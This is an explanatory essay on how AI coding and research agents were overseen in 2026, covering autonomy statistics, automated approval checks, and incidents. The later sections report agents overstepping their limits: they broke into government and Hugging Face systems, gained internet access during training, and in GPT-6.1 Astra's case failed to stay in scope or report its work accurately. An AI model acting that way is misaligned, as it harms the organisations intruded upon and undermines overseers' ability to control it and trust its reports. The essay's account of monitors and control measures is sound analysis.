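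Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's Claude Code let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something went wrong.

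This is what we would expect if waiting for approval discourages its use, since watching an agent takes some attention but doesn't make the agent wait. But the change in behaviour is less certain than the figures suggest, because people who use a product 750 times may have been more trusting from the start. Users also interrupt only after the agent has begun to act, when a bad edit can still be undone but an email may already have been sent.

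In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The median turn still lasted only about 45 seconds. The longest turns lengthened smoothly, without a jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and more ambitious projects explain part of the increase.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' agents. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. People were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. This gap may well widen as agents take on longer jobs, because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of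 steps grows.

Claude estimated these figures from limited information about each call. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. Businesses may be more careful, or less, with agents that handle money.

### Approval by machine

In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI gave users a way to replace most approval requests with an automated check. Before OpenAI introduced its version in April, Codex users could either approve actions frequently or give the agent full access, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. With the new check, sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval.

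OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The main agent works in the same sandbox, with the same limits on files and network access. If it wants to go beyond them, a second agent, instead of the user, reads the request and a short record of the session and decides whether to allow it. After three refusals in a row, the software stops the main agent. Requests to take control of an application on the user's computer still go to the user.

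Claude Code's automated check became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the check to most of its other apps. Large companies could opt in at first, and Anthropic gave their administrators time to review the check before making it their default. Anthropic also stopped charging individual and team users for the tokens the check uses, which removes one more reason to switch it off.

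Fixed permission rules still apply under Anthropic's system, but the software ignores any user-set rule broad enough to let almost any command skip the check. A user who had allowed every command is therefore more restricted than before. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

In the invented example, replacing the employee with a check that costs one cent would cut the cost of protection from $2.20 to $0.21 a task. The break-even cost of a failure would fall from $24,400 to about $2,300, provided the check prevents as many failures as the employee did. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests the check could prevent more, because the testers let most of the dangerous commands through.

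These products still limit what the agent can do, but a model can now review an action without a person having to agree to it, and that model may share the main agent's mistakes. OpenAI recommends using its reviewer alongside a well-designed sandbox. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Some users had already removed their limits. By Anthropic's count, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the product to stop asking about a type of command. The payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check because engineers who were tired of approval requests had begun to bypass the checks. For these users, the automated check restores some of the limits they had removed.

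The two companies released similar features within a few weeks of each other, as one would expect if they were competing to save users time. The timing doesn't prove that competition was the cause, because people tired of approving commands would have wanted the feature even if there had been only one company. Both companies relaxed the requirement for human approval of routine actions but kept sandboxes and permission rules.

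### What agents' excesses cost in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show what can happen to a company when its agents exceed their authority. In June, an OpenAI agent researching Australian health spending gained access to a government statistics service and three other government systems, according to Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports that the statistics service held no individual claims. Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell them.

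In July, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. In September, another model gained limited internet access during training, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By the time training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had fixed weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

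OpenAI then cut off internet access during the training of its most advanced models, and says it will keep it off until it has adequate safeguards. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company also spent a vast amount of computing power searching its own training environments for weaknesses. Both measures are a burden for a company in a close race, which suggests that competition does not always remove limits on authority.

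In late September, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the model didn't meet safety standards. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its scope and authorisation, or at telling users what kind of work it had done. A customer who gives an agent access to company files needs it to do both. OpenAI therefore treated obedience to limits as part of the product's quality, even though a benchmark of task success might not measure it.

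The commercial damage seems to have been moderate, however, and a company that can recover quickly still has a strong incentive to move fast. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than two months after the cancellation and a few days before Anthropic's planned stock-market debut. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had postponed its own listing until 2027, but Bloomberg doesn't attribute that to the incidents.

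Others also bore much of the loss. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that Hugging Face and the Australian government had to deal with intrusions into their systems, and that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each may have had to find out what the agents had done. Unless OpenAI compensates them, it bears only part of the loss, and the calculation that led it to tighten its limits understates their value.

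The UK's AI Security Institute tested agents from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks and found that they took real actions without the researchers' authorisation in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), according to UA.News. The rate should be much lower in ordinary use, because some of the tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as intended. The lawyer Everett Lupton concluded that nobody can follow every decision of a fast and complex agent. He recommends access restrictions, detailed logs and an automatic shutdown when an agent behaves unusually, none of which requires a person to approve each step.
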